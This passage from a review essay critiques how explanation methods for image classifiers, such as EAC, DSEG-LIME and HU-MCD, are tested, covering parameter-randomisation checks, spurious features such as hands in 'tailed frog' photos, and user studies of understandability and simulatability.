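Comparing the pictures by eye is therefore not enough, and measuring their overlap can also mislead. If an image has twenty masks of equal size and each explanation shows a random half of them, two unrelated explanations have an IoU of about ⅓. A better test would keep the masks fixed, correlate their scores before and after scrambling, and check how much of the correlation comes from mask size.

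Knab and colleagues ran a randomisation check on SAM-based methods by changing the network's parameters and counting how often the explanation then led to a different prediction. On EfficientNetB4, this happened for 74 of 100 images with DSEG-LIME and for 66 to 70 with superpixels. On a ResNet, it happened for 45 of 50 images with both EAC and DSEG-LIME, and for 40 to 46 with superpixels. They take the EfficientNet result to confirm that the segmentation does not bias the explanations. But a network with randomised parameters will usually predict a different class for any image, so the count doesn't measure whether the ranking of the masks changed. In their appendix, they instead interpret similar results on ResNet-101 as a sign of "inherent randomness" in the explanations.

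*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) makes the right comparison for SEAMS, a method that produces soft masks without SAM, by generating masks for 100 ImageNet photographs before and after randomising all the network's weights. The two sets of masks had a correlation of 0.278 and an IoU of only 0.042, so SEAMS depends on what the network learned. No such comparison seems to exist for EAC, DSEG-LIME or HU-MCD.

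The result also depends on which layer is shuffled. When *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* shuffled only the fourth layer of its network, the new map still had a correlation of 0.92 with the old one, but shuffling only the first layer reduced the correlation to 0.11. The check is also easy to pass, because a program that gave every mask a random score would pass it.

### The hands and the frog

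In an ordinary network, HU-MCD found human hands as a concept for "tailed frog", presumably because people often hold these frogs for the camera. Grobrügge and colleagues present this as a sign of a spurious correlation among the images and suggest that HU-MCD's scores can show how much such concepts matter. The finding is useful for understanding the photographs, but nobody planted the hands, so there is no known answer to compare the scores with. The paper also reports no separate test of whether the network relies on them.

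*Fine-Tuning Text-To-Image Diffusion Models for Class-Wise Spurious Feature Generation* (2024) describes the Spurious ImageNet dataset's definitions, which suggest two tests. The first is to show the network photographs of hands without a frog and check whether it predicts "tailed frog". The second is to show it hands holding another kind of frog and check whether it still prefers "tailed frog" to the correct class. A positive result on either test would be strong evidence that the network relies on hands. A negative result would not rule out a weaker effect, since hands might raise the "tailed frog" logit without changing the prediction. Comparing the same frog with and without a hand would measure that effect directly.

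### Signals that are too simple, or have no mask

An explanation method that finds planted features may still miss ordinary ones. Researchers plant signals that a network will learn easily and use almost every time, such as a tag that reliably marks one class. An ordinary network may combine fur, ears, posture and background, each with a moderate effect that depends on the others. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses an obvious tag is unlikely to detect subtler features.

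The size of the signal also matters when the regions come from SAM. With DSEG-LIME's minimum region size of 500 pixels, a hospital tag of 20 by 20 pixels would become part of the region next to it. An explanation could then attribute the tag's effect to a hand, even if the surrogate was perfect.

Blur is even harder to isolate with a mask. Even if SAM returned a mask for the blurred background, hiding it would remove the scenery along with the blur, so the score would not separate their effects. Adebayo and colleagues isolate the effect of blur in their spurious score by adding it to a photograph that lacks it and leaving the scenery in place.

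## Studies with people

Even an explanation that identifies the right feature is useless to someone who can't understand it, so the EAC, HU-MCD and DSEG-LIME papers tested their explanations on people as well as on networks. All three methods clearly beat the methods they were compared with, but participants could do well in each study without learning anything about the network.

### Choosing the most understandable picture

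Sun and colleagues recruited six graduate students in related fields and trained them for about 15 minutes. The researchers took 100 photographs from ImageNet and 100 from COCO, and made eight explanations for each, one with EAC and seven with other methods. Three students saw each photograph with its explanations in shuffled order, and each student picked the one they found most understandable.

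At least two of the three students agreed on 184 of the 200 photographs, and they chose EAC for 137 of those. DeepLIFT came second with 13. (Sun and colleagues give the second-best method's total as seven, but that is its total for COCO alone.) If the students had picked at random, two or more would have agreed on only about a third of the photographs, so the preference for EAC was real and consistent.

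Six students from one field are a small sample, and shuffling the pictures did little to hide which method made them. EAC's cut-outs follow the outlines of objects, so a student would soon recognise the style. Each student judged 100 photographs in about 45 minutes, or 27 seconds for each set of eight pictures. That is enough time for a first impression but not for much thought about how a network works. The question didn't require such thought, because a student could pick the clearest picture without knowing what the network had predicted. Sun and colleagues don't mention telling the students the prediction.

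### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues gave 41 online participants a task with right and wrong answers. Each question showed a photograph with one region highlighted, next to five groups of example regions, each representing one concept from the same class. Participants chose the group that the highlighted region belonged to, and if they were unsure, they could choose up to three groups or none. Everyone answered 15 questions, five each for HU-MCD, ACE and MCD. They also marked which concepts they recognised and described each of those in one or two words.

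| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regions matched correctly | 70% | 43% | 31% |
| Concepts recognised | 67% | 46% | 50% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

The last two rows compare the participants' descriptions using GloVe, which represents every word as a list of 300 numbers learned from the contexts in which the word appears. The similarity of two descriptions with lists a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

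similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Identical descriptions score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. "Wheel" and "tyre" should score fairly high because writers use them in similar contexts. The average score should be high for descriptions of the same concept, which would mean that different people saw the same thing in it, and low for descriptions of different concepts of one class, which would mean that people could tell the concepts apart.

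The gap between the two averages is 0.21 for HU-MCD, 0.10 for ACE and 0.03 for MCD. People's descriptions of different MCD concepts were almost as similar as their descriptions of the same concept. MCD's concepts made sense individually but looked alike, which explains why people recognised half of them but matched only 31% of the regions. The measure is crude because words for different things, such as "head" and "tail", also appear in similar contexts.

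The 70% is hard to interpret on its own because Grobrügge and colleagues don't explain how they scored an answer with two or three choices. If one correct choice was enough, a person who always picked three groups at random would score 60%. They also excluded participants who scored below 20%, which they treat as the chance level. Both decisions apply to all three methods, so their ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

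In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) later repeated the task with 58 people and their own method, which takes concept names from a language model and finds the matching regions with SAM. Their method scored 72%, MCD 34% and ACE 58%. ACE scored 15 points more than in the earlier study, which shows how much the percentages can shift. They didn't test HU-MCD, so their 72% is not evidence that their concepts are easier to recognise than HU-MCD's. Their p-value for the difference between ACE and MCD also looks odd. It is 0.028, almost the same as the 0.029 in the earlier study, although the difference was twice as large and they had more participants.

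This task measures whether a concept's examples look alike to people and differ from those of other concepts. Because HU-MCD groups regions by the network's own features, a high score on the task means that regions the network represents similarly also look similar to people. The researchers used the importance scores only to select each class's ten most influential concepts, from which they drew the candidates. The participants didn't use those scores, so they would have done just as well if HU-MCD had ranked the ten concepts in the wrong order.

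### Ranking explanations of a known prediction

Knab and colleagues had the largest sample, with 59 people from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and 28 from near their research group. Participants saw 20 photographs, each with the class EfficientNetB4 had predicted and five explanations. They ranked the explanations from 1 to 5 (best) by how well they explained that class.

Explanations with SAM masks had an average rank of 4.16 (higher is better), compared with 3.25 for the best of four superpixel algorithms. They came first in 1,042 of 1,740 rankings, or 60%, compared with 20% expected by chance. LIME scored the regions in all five versions, so the preference must come from how the image was divided, which was not necessarily true in the EAC study.

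However, participants knew the predicted class. Someone asked to choose the picture that best explains "airplane" will probably choose the one that shows the airplane. The ranking therefore measures how well an explanation matches what people expect the network to use. This didn't always match the effect on the network. People ranked Watershed's superpixels fourth out of five, although on the full set of 100 images these superpixels came first at preserving the prediction when shown alone and second at changing it when hidden. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that an intuitive explanation may not reflect how the network works, and say this is why they also ran removal tests.

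### Trust in a neat outline

Neither Sun and colleagues nor Knab and colleagues tested a placebo, such as a program that ignores the network and cuts out the object named in the label. Sun and colleagues' students would probably have found such a program's pictures very understandable, and Knab and colleagues' participants would probably have ranked them near the top. We therefore can't tell how much of EAC's or DSEG-LIME's success depended on information about the network.

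People may trust a classifier because its explanation looks sensible. Sun and colleagues warn that EAC might mislead doctors by highlighting something irrelevant in a medical image, such as a cat or a train, but a doctor would notice that mistake. A clean outline of a tumour would be more dangerous if the network had actually relied on a hospital tag, because nothing in the picture would look wrong.

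Some evidence for this risk comes from explanations in words. *When AI Persuades* (2026) compared ordinary and adversarial explanations given to people who made decisions with advice from an AI system. People placed nearly the same trust in both kinds, and their trust depended mainly on how plausible the explanation was. An outline around the expected object is plausible in the same way, but nobody seems to have run this experiment with concept masks.

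Sun and colleagues would rightly reply that an explanation must be understandable as well as faithful. A list of the contributions of all 2,048 features in a ResNet-50 would be exact, but no doctor could use it. Readable explanations can also help people judge when to rely on a model. *Explaining Facial Expression Recognition* (2025) tested pictures that explain a prediction through facial action units, small movements such as raising an eyebrow. These pictures helped people trust the model appropriately, compared with no explanation and with other kinds of picture, but on their own they did not improve people's understanding of how the model worked.

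But the reply only shows that explanations must be readable as well as faithful. A method's popularity can't make up for doubtful faithfulness. It would be better to test both requirements together by asking people to predict what the network will do. They will have to guess if they can't read the explanation, and they will predict wrongly if it misleads them.

### Predicting what the network will do

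*ConSim* (2025) calls this property simulatability, and reports that it found no earlier work testing it for concept-based explanations. A researcher could test it by showing people explanations from the wolf classifier that relied on snow, then asking what the classifier would predict for the same wolf on grass. People who saw the snow highlighted should answer "husky", while those who saw a cut-out of the wolf would probably answer "wolf". None of the three studies above asked people to predict a classifier's output for new or altered images.

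The closest recent study, *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026), used explanations built from parts of birds. It was a pilot with 33 people and four methods, each applied to its own network. IsoPartFormer, the paper's own method, processes each part of the bird separately, so the evidence credited to a part can come only from that part. ProtoViT matches small patches to training examples, PDiscoFormer colours the bird's parts by importance, and Grad-CAM produces a heatmap.

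In one task, participants saw four explanations of the same photograph, each giving the evidence for a different, unnamed species. They chose the one they thought belonged to the true species, and the researchers counted how often the species they picked matched the network's prediction. In another task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the network's prediction was right.

| Method | Chose the same species as the network | Accepted right predictions | Accepted wrong predictions |
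|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 52% | 66% | 59% |
| ProtoViT | 46% | 65% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 38% | 72% | 43% |
| PDiscoFormer | 33% | 78% | 76% |

Chance in the first column is 25%. Tomczyk and colleagues take their result as a sign that faithful explanations make a network's decisions easier to anticipate. The evidence is thin, because each figure comes from 99 answers and IsoPartFormer leads ProtoViT by only five. The methods' ranking also doesn't match their faithfulness. When the researchers removed parts from the images, PDiscoFormer's claimed contributions predicted the effects better than ProtoViT's (rank correlations of 0.34 versus 0.11), yet people anticipated ProtoViT's network more often. Participants were trying to identify the bird, not predict the network's decision, so the first column measures prediction only indirectly.

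The last two columns are more worrying for anyone who uses explanations to catch errors. With PDiscoFormer's coloured parts, people accepted wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. Grad-CAM's blurry heatmap, which has no parts, was the most useful for telling them apart. The sample is small and the parts are not SAM masks, but this is a clear case of people accepting part-based explanations that they could not use to spot wrong predictions.

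In prediction studies with photographs, people can also recognise the object themselves, so someone who sees a train will predict "train" whatever the explanation highlights. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using meaningless curves. A simulated AI labelled each curve by whether a certain stretch contained a peak or a valley. Since the curves were full of similar bumps, people needed the highlighting to find the right stretch. To make the explanations less correct, the researchers shifted the highlighting so that it covered only part of that stretch, without changing how the highlighting looked. Each of the 200 participants saw one level of correctness, practised on 20 curves with feedback, and then predicted the AI's label for 20 more.

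| Share of the highlighting in the right place | Labels predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so highlighting that was 70% correct was almost useless. The difference between 85% and 100% correct was too uncertain to interpret. Small losses of faithfulness may matter little to users, but errors with concept masks are rarely small. If a surrogate ranks the wrong mask first, the highlighting moves to a different object, unless the two masks overlap.

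Even with perfect highlighting, many participants stayed close to chance, and only 14 of 51 could describe the rule the AI used. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with how well they predicted the AI only when the highlighting was fully correct. This weakens the case for asking people which explanation they like, as the EAC and DSEG-LIME studies did, because people's opinions were least informative when the explanations were faulty.

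Earlier studies of heatmaps had similar results. According to Baer and colleagues, Colin and colleagues (2022) showed people heatmaps together with a network's outputs and asked them to predict its output for new images. Heatmaps with better faithfulness scores did not reliably lead to better predictions, and on some datasets they led to worse ones. The heatmaps also differed in complexity, so faithfulness itself may not have caused this result.

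Studies with people are slow and expensive, so *ConSim* uses language models instead. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) repeats and extends that work and finds that the language models can bypass the explanations. A person who recognises the train does much the same thing, so replacing people makes the test cheaper but doesn't remove its main weakness.

The FunnyBirds dataset could help with this weakness for concept masks, since nobody can recognise its invented species from real life. Participants could see a bird with its scored masks and predict whether the network would still name the same species if the beak were removed. One group should see the real scores, another the same masks with the scores shuffled, and a third no explanation. The first two groups would see equally neat outlines, so any advantage of the first over the second would have to come from the scores.
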